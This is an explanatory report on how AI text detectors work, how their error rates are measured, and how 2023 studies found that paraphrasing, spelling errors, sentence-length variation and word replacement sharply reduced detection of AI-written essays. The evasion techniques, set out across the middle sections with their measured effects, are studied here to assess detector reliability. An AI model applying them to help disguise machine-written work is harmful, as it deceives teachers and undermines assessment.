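# The accuracy of AI text detectors on student writing, and why it falls when text is reworded

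## How AI text detectors work and how their errors are counted

An AI text detector is a program that estimates, from the wording alone, whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Schools and universities turned to detectors within months. GPTZero, one of the first, came out in January 2023 and had half a million users in a week, as Tian recounts in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*. Turnitin, which already sold plagiarism checking to universities, added a detector that spring. The detector checked 38 million submissions in six weeks, as THE Journal reported in *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023).

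People disagree about how accurate AI text detectors are. Vendors report error rates of about 1% or less, while critics point to students who were wrongly flagged and to AI text that passes as human after someone rewords it. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly the result of people using the same name for different measures of error.

A plagiarism checker searches existing documents for passages that match the submission, so a teacher can open the matched source and compare the two. An AI detector assesses only whether the wording resembles AI writing. It has no source to show, because newly generated text usually exists nowhere else. Turnitin puts both results in one report but computes the similarity and AI percentages independently, so an essay can score zero on one and very high on the other.

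### Why generated text is predictable

A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program writes by picking one of these tokens, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers usually set it to pick from the more probable tokens, because picking very improbable ones makes the text incoherent.

Generated text tends to use more predictable words than human text, and a second language model can measure the difference. In *GLTR*, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) ran finished texts through GPT-2 and looked up where each word ranked in GPT-2's list of likely next words. Human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.41 times as often as generated texts did.

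Perplexity puts the same idea into one number for a whole text. Take the probability that a language model gives to each word in turn, p₁, p₂ and so on up to the last word, number L. Then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(−1/L)

Low values mean predictable wording. Suppose two sentences both open with "The kettle boiled, so" and then part ways. The probabilities here are invented.

| Continuation | Probability of each word | Product | Perplexity |
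| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| she made tea | 0.5, 0.4, 0.625 | 0.125 | 2 |
| grandmother resigned loudly | 0.01, 0.001, 0.0125 | 0.000000125 | 200 |

A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty at each step was, on average, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely words, and a perplexity of 200 means it was equivalent to a choice among 200. The number depends on which model does the scoring, so there is no universal cut-off. GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* gives a threshold of 85, above which a text was more likely than not to have a human author, but this threshold applies only to the company's old method.

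Burstiness is the variation in perplexity within a text. For example, a paragraph whose four sentences have perplexities of 5, 45, 10 and 20 is burstier than one with 18, 20, 22 and 20, though both average 20. Tian argued that people vary their phrasing while a language model applies the same rule throughout, so text with little variation is more likely to be AI-written. Some writers use "burstiness" to mean variation in sentence length, which is easier to see but is a different measurement.

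Variation in sentence perplexity can still help detectors tell AI text from human writing. In *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026), it was one of the two most informative of the more than 60 features given to a classifier. The study's AI texts came from ChatGPT and Mistral-7B, a small open model, so the result may not carry over to the models students use now.

### Detectors that compute a score from word probabilities

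Probability-based detectors need no training on labelled examples. GLTR, the simplest of them, leaves the reader to decide whether a text was generated. It colours each word by its place in a language model's ranking of likely next words: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. Generated text comes out mostly green and yellow. In a 2019 test by Gehrmann and colleagues, 35 students told real texts from generated ones 54% of the time without the colours and 72% with them, though the generated text was much clumsier than today's.

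A text's perplexity depends partly on its topic, so a detector that relies only on a perplexity threshold can misjudge who wrote it. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer will contain word combinations that look very unlikely without the request. The detector has only the answer, so it measures high perplexity and labels the text as human-written. It can also make the opposite error and label a person's formulaic writing as machine-generated, because such writing has low perplexity.

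DetectGPT deals with this by comparing a text with near-copies of itself. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, started from a guess about what small changes do. A generated text has already been through a process that favours likely words, so almost any small change should make it less likely. A human text never went through that process, and a small change may push its probability up or down. The method has three steps, which *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) labels perturb, score and compare:

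1. A second model makes slightly altered copies of the passage, each with a few short stretches of words replaced. Mitchell and colleagues used up to 100 copies.
2. The language model under suspicion computes the log probability of the original and of every copy.
3. The detector subtracts the copies' average from the original's value, divides by the spread among the copies, and flags the passage if the result is above a set level.

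In an invented example, a generated passage has a log probability of −200 and its copies average −230, a drop of 30. A human passage has a log probability of −260 and its copies average −262, a drop of 2. If the spread is 10 in both cases, dividing the drop by the spread gives scores of 3.0 and 0.2. The human passage has the lower log probability, but the score depends only on the drop and the spread.

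Mitchell and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On news articles from GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT reached 0.95, against 0.81 for the best earlier method. It barely improved on earlier methods for short stories, because they already did well there. The standard version needs word probabilities from the model that wrote the text, but a teacher does not know which model that was, and ChatGPT did not provide its probabilities. The method is also slow, since the model has to score every altered copy of the text. *Fast-DetectGPT* avoids this delay by using the conditional probability of each word in the original.

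Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, goes at the capybara problem directly. It uses two closely related language models. One measures the perplexity of the text. The detector also compares the two models' predictions at every position, to see how surprising one model's likely next words would be to the other. Hans and colleagues call this the cross-perplexity. The score is a ratio:

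Binoculars score = log perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

A strange topic raises both numbers, so much of its effect cancels out in the ratio. The ratio then shows how surprising the actual words are compared with those a language model would have produced in the same place. People tend to depart further from the predictions than a closely related model does, so a low ratio suggests AI. The capybara passage had a log perplexity of 2.20, above the average even for human text, but its ratio was 0.73, well under the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classed it as AI-written. Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT texts while flagging one human text in 10,000.

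That was in 2024, and the method seems to work less well on text from newer models. In *GPTZero*, the company's technical report, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested it on text from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. With the cut-off set so that 1% of human texts were flagged, Binoculars caught 41.9% of AI essays and none of the AI-written scientific abstracts. Fast-DetectGPT caught 33% of the essays. The exact figures are open to some doubt, because GPTZero sells a competing product and ran Binoculars with a pair of Llama 2 models instead of the Falcon models Hans and colleagues used. Adam and colleagues' explanation is still plausible: these detectors score text with old, small models, whose predictions no longer closely match what current models write.

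### Detectors that learn from examples

Developers train a classifier by collecting texts they know to be human or AI writing and adjusting a neural network until its output matches those labels. They don't specify which features the network should use. Pangram, a company that makes this type of detector, compares the result to a map on which similar texts lie close together. The detector places a new text on the map and classifies it by whether the writing around it is human or AI.

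The network will use any difference it finds between human and AI texts, including useless ones. In one dataset that Adam and colleagues describe, the human scientific papers were all in lower case with odd spacing, while the AI versions had normal capitals. A network could score very well on that dataset without learning anything about style. It could also rely on length, since AI answers tend to be longer than human ones. To prevent this, Baidya and colleagues paired each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its length.

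Pangram made the AI text in its training data resemble the human text. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a pool of about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier so that it would contain hardly any AI text. For each human document in the training set, a language model wrote a "mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length. An essay, for example, would be paired with an AI essay with a matching title.

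More data of this kind stopped helping after about 40,000 examples per type of text, and accuracy stayed below 98%. Most examples had become too easy to teach the network anything. So Emi and Spero went looking for hard ones:

1. Train a first version of the classifier on a random sample of human texts and their mirrors.
2. Run it over the large pool of human documents and collect those it wrongly flags as AI.
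3. Generate a mirror for each of these, and add both to the training set.
4. Retrain, and repeat for as long as the classifier improves.

Most of the extra training therefore uses human writing that somewhat resembles AI writing. On human documents that Pangram had kept out of training, the share wrongly flagged as AI-written fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. The effect on student writing is less clear. Pangram had only 23,000 student texts, too few for this method, and its report states that performance on student writing did not change. A table in the same report contradicts this, showing the error rate on those texts falling from 0.75% to 0.04%. All of these figures come from Pangram itself.

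Trained classifiers are least accurate on writing unlike their training data. The ones that Baidya and colleagues built on standard neural networks reached an AUROC of at least 0.994 on familiar text, but all of them did worse on text from a different dataset. Emi and Spero's detector, however, wrongly flagged only 0.8% of emails from the energy company Enron, even though they had kept all email out of its training data. Breadth of training data probably accounts for much of the difference. For a school, it remains unclear how closely its own students' essays resemble the vendor's training data.

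### What Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram report

All three companies now use trained classifiers. GPTZero originally used perplexity and burstiness but says it dropped both in autumn 2023. Some sources still describe it as a perplexity detector, including the research group Epoch AI in its 2026 test of commercial products. Turnitin says it did not program its model to look for either quantity.

Turnitin's model gives every sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account. Sentences that score over a threshold count as AI, and the teacher sees the percentage of evaluated sentences that do. Turnitin excludes lists, references, tables and code. The company changed the model's architecture in October 2026 to perform better where human and AI text meet. According to Turnitin's *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023), the previous design cut a paper into overlapping segments of five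 to ten sentences.

Turnitin's detector needs at least 300 words of continuous prose. The company doubled the minimum from 150 words in May 2023 because the detector did better on longer texts. If the result is between 1% and 19%, the teacher sees only an asterisk, with no figure and no highlighted sentences. Turnitin withholds these results because its tests found more false alarms in that range, according to its *AI writing detection in the classic report view*. In 2023, the asterisk appeared beside the figure.

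The company aims to flag fewer than 1% of documents written entirely by humans, and tests each new version of its detector on 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT. To keep false flags low, it accepts that the detector will miss some AI text. In its example, a paper scored as 50% AI-written might really be 65% AI-written, so the detector would have missed nearly a quarter of the AI text.

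GPTZero's classifier gives a probability to each of three classes: human, AI and mixed. A score of 80% AI is the program's confidence in that label, not the share of the essay that AI wrote, as Barlow explains in *How AI Content Detectors Work To Check For AI*. Adam and colleagues added the mixed class because "50% AI" alone could mean either certainty that AI wrote half of the text or a 50% chance that it wrote all of it. GPTZero also scores individual sentences, and a last step adjusts the probabilities to make false accusations rarer. There is little public evidence on short texts, but *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Educational Content* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPTZero had trouble below 250 characters, about three lines of print.

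Pangram divides a text into sections and labels each one as human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated. Version 3.1, released in January 2026, needs at least 75 words (Pangram, 2026), up from 50 the year before. Pangram (2025) explained that it sets a minimum because single clues are weak and a detector needs a fair number of them. For example, the word "delve" was almost 15 times as common in the AI texts Pangram had collected as in the human ones, but a human writer might also use it.

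### Counting the errors

Whatever the method, someone has to choose the score at which the program flags a text. In a made-up example, a detector scores 1,000 essays written by students and 200 written by a language model.

| Score | Human essays | AI essays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.25 | 900 | 10 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 30 | 30 |
| Above 0.75 | 10 | 140 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 |

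If the threshold is 0.50, the detector flags 40 of the 1,000 human essays, a false positive rate of 4%. It misses 30 of the 200 AI essays, a false negative rate of 15%, so its detection rate is 85%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false positive rate to 1%, but the detector then misses 60 AI essays and its detection rate drops to 70%. This 70% is its detection rate at 1% false positives. Researchers like this measure because it holds every detector to the same limit on false accusations, so a vendor cannot improve its figure by flagging more essays of both kinds.

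AUROC needs no threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one AI essay and one human essay in which the AI essay has the higher score. Across the 200,000 pairs here, with ties inside a row counted as half, it is 0.96. That looks excellent, but the detector misses 30% of AI essays at a 1% false positive rate. The gap can be wider in practice. In GPTZero's test on essays, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.835 and caught 41.9% of AI essays. Hans and colleagues made the same criticism of AUROC in 2024 and instead reported detection at a false positive rate of 0.01%, which takes a great many human texts to measure. Even if a detector flags none of 500 human texts, its true false positive rate could still be about 0.6%.

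Accuracy is the share of all texts that a detector classifies correctly. Most advertisements quote it, but it is the least useful of the measures because it doesn't separate false accusations from missed AI text. In the table, accuracy is 94.2% at both thresholds, although the detector accuses 40 students at one and 10 at the other. A detector that is 99% accurate on 1,000 essays, half of them AI-written, makes ten mistakes, which could be any mix of innocent students accused and AI essays missed. If only ten of the 1,000 essays were AI-written, a program that never flagged anything would also be 99% accurate.

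In 2024, Emi and Spero found opposite faults in two commercial detectors, though as competitors they had an interest in finding faults. GPTZero missed 10% of AI texts but rarely flagged human ones, while Originality.ai flagged 9% of human texts. GPTZero's current explainer gives an accuracy of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, which together imply that the detector also misses 1% of AI texts.

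A detector's accuracy also depends on the mix of AI and human texts in the test. OpenAI reported in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) that its classifier, launched that January, caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. At those rates, its accuracy would be 58.5% on a test set that was half AI texts and almost 88% on one that was 95% human. OpenAI had warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and it withdrew the tool on July 20, 2023, because of its low accuracy.

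A detector's measured error rate depends partly on whether a "mixed" verdict counts as a hit or a miss. Epoch AI ran 297 AI-written passages in the style of particular authors through several detectors and counted only a plain "AI" verdict as correct. By that rule, Pangram missed 10.1% of the passages and GPTZero missed 10.8%. Counting "mixed" as detection would have lowered Pangram's rate to 6.1%, a difference of 12 passages, and GPTZero's to 8.8%. Adam and colleagues use the more generous approach for their AUROC figures, adding together the probabilities of all non-human classes.

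The "mixed" label covers different situations. Pangram separates texts in which a person and a program wrote different passages from texts that a program edited throughout. According to Pangram, an earlier version of its detector sometimes mislabeled long, entirely AI-written texts as "mixed". The label is also wrong on an entirely human essay. Epoch AI would have counted that as a false positive, though neither detector returned "mixed" on any of its 495 human passages. A published false positive rate that leaves out "mixed" verdicts on human essays will be too low for any school that questions students over a "mixed" result.

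## The 2023 tests of detectors on reworded AI text

Academic researchers began testing detectors on reworded AI text in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. The detectors caught most unedited ChatGPT text, but missed most of it once a paraphrasing program had rewritten it. Detectors and language models have both changed since then, but people still quote the 2023 figures, sometimes wrongly.

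### Fourteen detectors in the spring of 2023

Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, tested 14 detectors on 54 English texts. Nine researchers supplied six texts each. Each wrote one undergraduate-level text in English and one text in another language, which a program translated into English. The other four came from ChatGPT. Two were left unchanged, the researcher edited one by hand, and a paraphrasing program rewrote the last. None of the human writing had ever been online, so no language model could have trained on it.

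Detectors report their verdicts in different forms, so Weber-Wulff and colleagues sorted the verdicts into five grades. For an AI-written text, a verdict was fully correct if the detector put the chance of AI authorship at 80% or more, partly correct from 60% to 80%, unclear from 40% to 60%, and partly or fully wrong below that. They calculated accuracy in several ways and averaged the results. The strictest method counted only fully correct verdicts. Another added half a point for each partly correct one. A third gave 16 points for a fully correct verdict and 8, 4, 2 and 1 for the grades below it, then divided the total by the maximum possible score.

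The 14 detectors averaged 96% accuracy on the texts that people wrote in English and about 20 points lower on the translated ones. Their average accuracy was 74% on unedited ChatGPT text, 42% on the hand-edited texts and 26% on the machine-paraphrased ones. Some researchers rewrote their text heavily while others replaced only a few words, so the 42% is an average over very different amounts of editing.

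Much of the loss in accuracy came from detectors classifying AI text as human, rather than from unclear verdicts. They classified about 21% of the plain ChatGPT texts as human, 52% of the hand-edited ones and 71% of the paraphrased ones. One detector, Content at Scale, never classified any text as AI-written. It was right about all 18 human texts and wrong about all the others, for an accuracy of 33%.

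Turnitin did best, with verdicts that were at least partly correct on all 18 plain ChatGPT texts and no false flags on the 18 human ones. But it missed four of the nine hand-edited texts and six of the nine paraphrased ones. Its overall accuracy was 76% on the strictest count and 81% when partly correct verdicts counted in full. On the averaged count, no detector reached 80%. Unlike the makers of the free tools, Turnitin had offered the researchers access and knew that their documents were part of a test.

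Weber-Wulff said the tools "don't work", according to MIT Technology Review's *AI-text detection tools are really easy to fool* (2023). Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who had no part in the study, agreed that many of the tools were inaccurate but pointed out that Turnitin had detected some AI text with few false positives. The data support his point for plain ChatGPT text, but even Turnitin missed two-thirds of the paraphrased text. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, wished the study had covered models other than ChatGPT.

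### Three language models and six alterations

*Simple techniques to bypass GenAI text detectors*, by Perkins, Roe and colleagues (2024), did cover other models. The researchers ran their tests in September and October 2023. They gave GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Bard, the Google chatbot now called Gemini, five writing tasks: a short university essay, a blog post, a cover letter, a school-level comparison and a magazine article. This produced 15 texts of around 500 words each.

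Perkins and colleagues then made six altered versions of each text. The model that had written the text produced five of them: one with spelling errors, one with more varied sentence lengths, one with simpler wording, one with denser wording, and one that imitated a second-language writer of English. A separate program paraphrased the text to make the sixth. One version was unusable, which left 89 altered texts. Ten texts by the university's staff and students served as human controls.

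The researchers ran these texts through seven detectors. They report 805 tests, which would be the total if every detector checked all 115 texts, but only 797 gave a valid result. They scored the verdicts in nearly the same way as Weber-Wulff and colleagues.

| Detector | Human texts flagged, out of 10 | Accuracy on unaltered AI text | Accuracy on altered AI text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copyleaks | 5 | 73.9% | 58.7% |
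| Crossplag | 3 | 54.3% | 32.4% |
| Turnitin | 0 | 50.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-2 Output Detector | 0 | 34.7% | 17.5% |
| ZeroGPT | 0 | 31.3% | 17.3% |
| GPTZero | 1 | 26.4% | 16.7% |
| GPTKit | 0 | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Mean | | 39.5% | 22.1% |

Copyleaks caught the most AI text, altered or not, but it also flagged half of the human texts. Each detector used its own threshold, so the table can't show whether Copyleaks was better at telling the two kinds of text apart or just flagged text more readily. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (2023) compared eight detectors on 124 pieces of student work from before ChatGPT and 40 pieces by ChatGPT. Copyleaks was the most accurate, and GPTKit was the best at avoiding false positives. GPTKit also avoided false positives in the test by Perkins and colleagues, but it hardly flagged anything there, so its threshold may explain that result.

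Turnitin lost 42.1 points, more than any other detector, and its score of 7.9% overstates how much altered text it caught. The third scoring method gives one point out of 16 even for a completely wrong verdict, so a detector that called every AI text human would still average about 2%. Turnitin judged 88 of the 104 AI texts, altered and unaltered, to be human.

Because the detectors' results vary so much, the 39.5% mean depends heavily on which ones the researchers included. According to a fact sheet from De La Salle University, Walters compared 16 detectors in 2023 and found three with high accuracy.

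Mean accuracy fell from 39.5% to 22.1%, a loss of a little under half. The abstract also gives a figure of 17.4%, which is the difference between the two means in percentage points. It is easy to mistake for an accuracy, especially in the abstract of the preprint, Perkins, Roe and colleagues (2024), *GenAI Detection Tools, Adversarial Techniques and Implications for Inclusivity in Higher Education*, where it comes shortly after the 39.5%. The Decoder's *Study cautions against use of AI text detection tools in higher education* wrongly reported that accuracy fell from 39.5% to 17.4%, and also mistook the 805 tests for 805 texts.

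### Why the starting point was so low

The detectors in Weber-Wulff's test averaged 74% accuracy on plain ChatGPT text, but detectors tested half a year later averaged 39.5% on unaltered AI text. Much of the difference comes from the choice of language models. The later detectors were 76.9% accurate on Bard's unaltered texts, 23.9% on GPT-4's and 17.7% on Claude 2's.

Crockett (2023) found a similar gap in *Testing the AI detectors 2*, a small study at the University of Northampton that November. ChatGPT and Claude 2 each wrote 25 essays of about 1,000 words, and Crockett put them through Copyleaks, GPTZero and Turnitin. Turnitin scored 24 of the Claude 2 essays at 0% AI and gave no result for the other. Copyleaks found no AI writing in 21 of the Claude 2 essays, but marked at least 70% of the text as AI in 24 of the 25 ChatGPT essays. Crockett concluded that the companies had tuned their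 detectors to ChatGPT and probably trained them on little or no text from Claude 2.

Turnitin's scores in the same study also varied with sentence style. Essays that ChatGPT wrote without instructions about sentence style scored between 64% and 100%. Those it wrote with such instructions scored between 0% and 100%, though nobody had reworded them.

In the study by Perkins and colleagues, a third of the texts came from Claude 2 and another third from GPT-4. Detection accuracy on these texts was already low before they were altered, so it could not fall much. The six alterations lowered accuracy by an average of 38.8 points on Bard's texts, 8 points on Claude 2's and about 6 points on GPT-4's. (The paper gives 7.6 for GPT-4, but the six figures behind it average 5.9.) Bard's texts account for roughly three-quarters of the overall drop.

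In both studies, paraphrasing reduced accuracy by similar amounts on text that the detectors could originally recognise. Weber-Wulff and colleagues measured a fall from 74% to 26% on ChatGPT's texts, a loss of 48 points. Perkins and colleagues measured a fall from 76.9% to 32.4% on Bard's, a loss of 44.5 points. The studies used different language models and partly different detectors. The overall mean of 22.1% obscures this similarity because it also includes texts that most detectors would have missed even without paraphrasing.

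### What each alteration did

Perkins and colleagues report the effect of each alteration both as an average over the three language models and for each model separately. The two sets of results agree only if two pairs of labels are swapped. The three figures labelled as imitation of a second-language writer (16.4%, 2.2% and 29.0%) average 15.9%, which is the overall result given for varied sentence length. The labels for simpler and denser wording are also swapped.

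| Label in the overall results | Label in the results by model | Overall accuracy | Bard | Claude 2 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 39.5% | 76.9% | 17.7% | 23.9% |
| Spelling errors | Spelling errors | 12.9% | 14.3% | 7.9% | 16.5% |
| Varied sentence length | Second-language imitation | 15.9% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 29.0% |
| Automatic paraphrase | Automatic paraphrase | 18.4% | 32.4% | 8.8% | 13.9% |
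| Simpler wording | Denser wording | 21.0% | 50.4% | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Second-language imitation | Varied sentence length | 27.7% | 57.7% | 14.1% | 11.3% |
| Denser wording | Simpler wording | 37.0% | 57.2% | 14.6% | 34.9% |

Only the results for spelling errors and paraphrase can safely be matched to a named technique. Perkins and colleagues concluded that varying sentence length made AI text almost undetectable and that denser wording had little effect on detection. Both conclusions depend on the labels in the overall results, which conflict with labels elsewhere in the paper, and nothing in the paper shows which set is correct.

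The same problem affects one of the study's odder findings, that two of the changes made GPT-4's text easier to detect. Accuracy rose from 23.9% to 29.0% with one change and to 34.9% with the other. These changes were second-language imitation and simpler wording under one set of labels, but varied sentence length and denser wording under the other. The rises also amount to only a few verdicts. With five texts and seven detectors, each figure comes from at most 35 tests, so about two verdicts going from wrong to right would produce the first rise and about four the second.

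Spelling errors had the largest effect, probably because language models rarely misspell words and the errors make a text look less predictable. But the misspelled texts generally contained at least 20 errors, or about one in every 25 words. Perkins and colleagues thought students were very unlikely to hand in such work and would get poor marks if they did. Some of the texts from Bard and Claude 2 were strange enough to make a marker suspicious without any detector.

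The paraphrased texts are closer to what a student might submit. Both groups of researchers thought it was probably more common for a student and an AI tool to revise a text in turns, but neither study tested such texts. The researchers expected detectors to do no better on them.

### The human controls

Average accuracy on the ten human texts was 67%, but the published figures imply that only nine of the 70 verdicts on those texts would have led to an accusation. Of the rest, 44 were fully correct, five were partly correct and 12 were unclear. Unclear verdicts count for little or nothing in the accuracy figure, although Perkins and colleagues thought they were unlikely to get a student into trouble.

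The detectors flagged human-written text as AI in nine of 70 tests, or about 13%. The paper reports 15% because its total leaves out the ten tests of GPTKit, which flagged none. The same omission makes the share of AI texts that detectors judged to be human slightly too low, at 65.7% instead of 68%.

Even the corrected rate is an average over seven products, and ten texts are too few to establish a rate for any one of them. Copyleaks flagged five of the ten, so its true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Turnitin flagged none, but its true rate could still be as high as about 26%. The choice of writers also matters in so small a sample. Some of these texts came from Vietnamese undergraduates, and several detectors at the time were prone to flagging second-language writers.

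The two studies also classified GPTZero's in-between verdicts differently. In the spring test, GPTZero had the highest false positive rate of the 14 detectors, flagging nine of 18 human texts. In all nine cases the verdict was that the text "may include parts written by AI", which Weber-Wulff and colleagues counted as a partial false positive. Perkins and colleagues classified the same wording as "unclear". Under their rule, GPTZero would have had no false positives in the spring test, but it would also have lost credit for 13 AI texts that received the same verdict.

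### AI versions of school essays

The two studies used 54 and 114 texts, while Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used thousands in *Hidding the Ghostwriters*. They started with ASAP, a collection researchers use to test automatic marking, which contains essays by American high school students on eight topics. They then had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Vicuna, a small open model, write new essays on the same topics, and called the resulting collection AIG-ASAP.

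A program then altered some of the AI essays, replacing individual words in one set and whole sentences in another. For a third set, the language models rewrote essays by real pupils. Whether these should count as AI-written is partly a matter of definition, because pupils wrote the originals.

Peng and colleagues tested four non-commercial detectors, all trained classifiers from academic research. The table shows the share of essays each detector flagged in the sets ChatGPT wrote or rewrote and in the pupils' own work.

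| Essays | ArguGPT | CheckGPT | RoBERTa-Single | RoBERTa-QA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain ChatGPT essays | 95.4% | 90.6% | 69.6% | 93.3% |
| Pupils' essays rewritten by ChatGPT | 84.6% | 72.1% | 53.1% | 71.8% |
| ChatGPT essays with sentences replaced | 61.0% | 57.3% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| ChatGPT essays with words replaced | 53.8% | 49.9% | 55.0% | 57.4% |
| Pupils' own essays | 30.8% | 0.5% | 9.1% | 10.2% |

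Replacing words weakened three of the four detectors the most, and the results for GPT-4's essays were similar. CheckGPT flagged only 0.5% of human essays, so even at a detection rate near 50%, a flag from it would have been informative. Peng and colleagues describe such a detection rate as almost equivalent to random guessing, but that would be true only if the detector also flagged half of all human essays.

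The paper's AUROC figures indicate worse performance than its detection rates do, and the two are hard to reconcile. For CheckGPT on the essays with replaced words, the AUROC is 0.51, practically chance. But if half of the AI essays scored above nearly every human essay, and the other half were indistinguishable from human ones, the AUROC would be about 0.75. Detection clearly fell a long way, but it is less certain how well the detectors could still separate AI essays from human ones.

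One plausible reason for the fall is that the altered essays were unlike the classifiers' training examples. Peng and colleagues checked this by giving two of the detectors further training on AI essays that included altered ones. RoBERTa-QA then flagged 82.7% of the essays that ChatGPT had rewritten, up from 71.8%, and its accuracy on human essays stayed about the same. Its detection rate on essays with replaced words rose only from 57.4% to 61.6%. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to explain a good part of why it missed rewritten essays, but not much of why it missed those with replaced words.

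Detection also depended on the kind of essay. After its extra training, RoBERTa-QA caught more than 92% of plain ChatGPT essays of every type. When words in the essays were replaced, it caught 74.7% of those responding to a source text, 58.6% of the narratives and 38.4% of the argumentative essays. Peng and colleagues suggest that replacement in an argumentative essay is more likely to change words that are essential to the argument.

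Replacing words to evade detection barely lowered the quality of ChatGPT's essays, judging by the scores. Peng and colleagues rated the essays out of ten with an automatic scorer they had trained on human marks. ChatGPT's plain essays averaged 8.20 and the versions with replaced words 8.12, both well above the pupils' own average of 6.25.

However, the scorer seems to have missed much of the damage done by word replacement. In one sample essay from Peng and colleagues, word replacement produced the non-words "timeed" and "dtime" and described a patient grandmother as "the epitome of taught". The scorer gave it 8.18, against 8.33 for the original. Two graduate students, who compared AI essays with human ones without knowing which was which, noticed more. They preferred the AI essay in 63% and 67% of pairs when it was unaltered, but in only 44% and 56% when a program had replaced some of its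 words. Both students were computer scientists, so an experienced teacher might well have been stricter.

### Products that have since changed

Some of the detectors in these tests soon disappeared. OpenAI withdrew its classifier a few months after the spring test. The education company Quill shut down its free checker in the summer of 2023 because newer AI tools had become too sophisticated for it, according to The Hechinger Report. Turnitin, GPTZero and Copyleaks are still on sale, but their makers have had several years to retrain them, so the 7.9% figure is not a reliable description of Turnitin today.

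The results for the research detectors do not apply to current commercial products either. A later comparison, the Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), found that commercial detectors did significantly better than open-source ones.

Commercial detectors may have become harder to fool quite quickly. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Text Detection*, Fishchuk and Braun (2024) tested commercial and research detectors on altered AI text. Most of the alterations had no significant effect on the newest commercial detectors, though no detector withstood all of them.

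## The argument that reliable detection is impossible, and the reply

Automatic paraphrasing can leave a detector almost unable to recognise AI text. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested DetectGPT on 300-token passages by GPT-2. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 70.3% of the original passages, 28.7% of the most lightly paraphrased ones and 4.6% of the most heavily paraphrased ones. Three English teachers and editors compared 60 paraphrases with the originals and rated them equivalent or nearly equivalent more than 80% of the time, though this sample left out the heaviest paraphrasing.

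DetectGPT did much better on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, than on text from the other models in the test. It caught at most 1% of unaltered GPT-3.5 text, so paraphrasing could hardly lower its detection rate. Researchers tried the same paraphraser again in 2026, on both human and AI text.

Also in March 2023, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues reported similar failures in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* and argued that even the best possible detector will become less reliable as language models get better at imitating people. Critics call this the impossibility result, though Sadasivan and colleagues describe it as a hardness result.

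### The limit on every detector

The argument depends on how much human and AI writing overlap. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines two lotteries, one for human writers and one for a language model, that each assign a probability to every possible essay. The detector is given an essay drawn from one of them and has to infer which. If both could have produced it, no detector can be certain.

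Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart the two lotteries are. It is the largest difference between the AI probability and the human probability of any group of essays. TV is 0 if the lotteries are identical and 1 if no essay could come from both. Suppose only four essays were possible, with these invented probabilities:

| Essay | Human lottery | AI lottery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 30% |
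| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 15% | 20% |
| D | 5% | 20% |

A detector that flags C and D catches 40% of AI texts and flags 20% of human ones, a gap of 20 points. No other choice of essays gives a larger gap, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2.

Whatever method a detector uses, the texts it flags at a given threshold are a group of texts like any other. Their AI probability cannot exceed their human probability by more than TV. Therefore

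detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

AUROC is the area under a graph of the detection rate against the false positive rate. At zero false positives, the detection rate can be at most TV. The limit then rises in step with the false positive rate until it reaches 1. The part of the graph that no detector can reach is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting this from 1 gives the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues:

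AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68 for a TV of 0.2, and 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995 for a TV of 0.9.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The best detector may not reach these limits. In the four-essay example, the highest achievable AUROC is 0.64. For plagiarism cases, Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that a reliable detector should catch over 90% of AI text with under 1% false positives, which requires a TV above 0.89.

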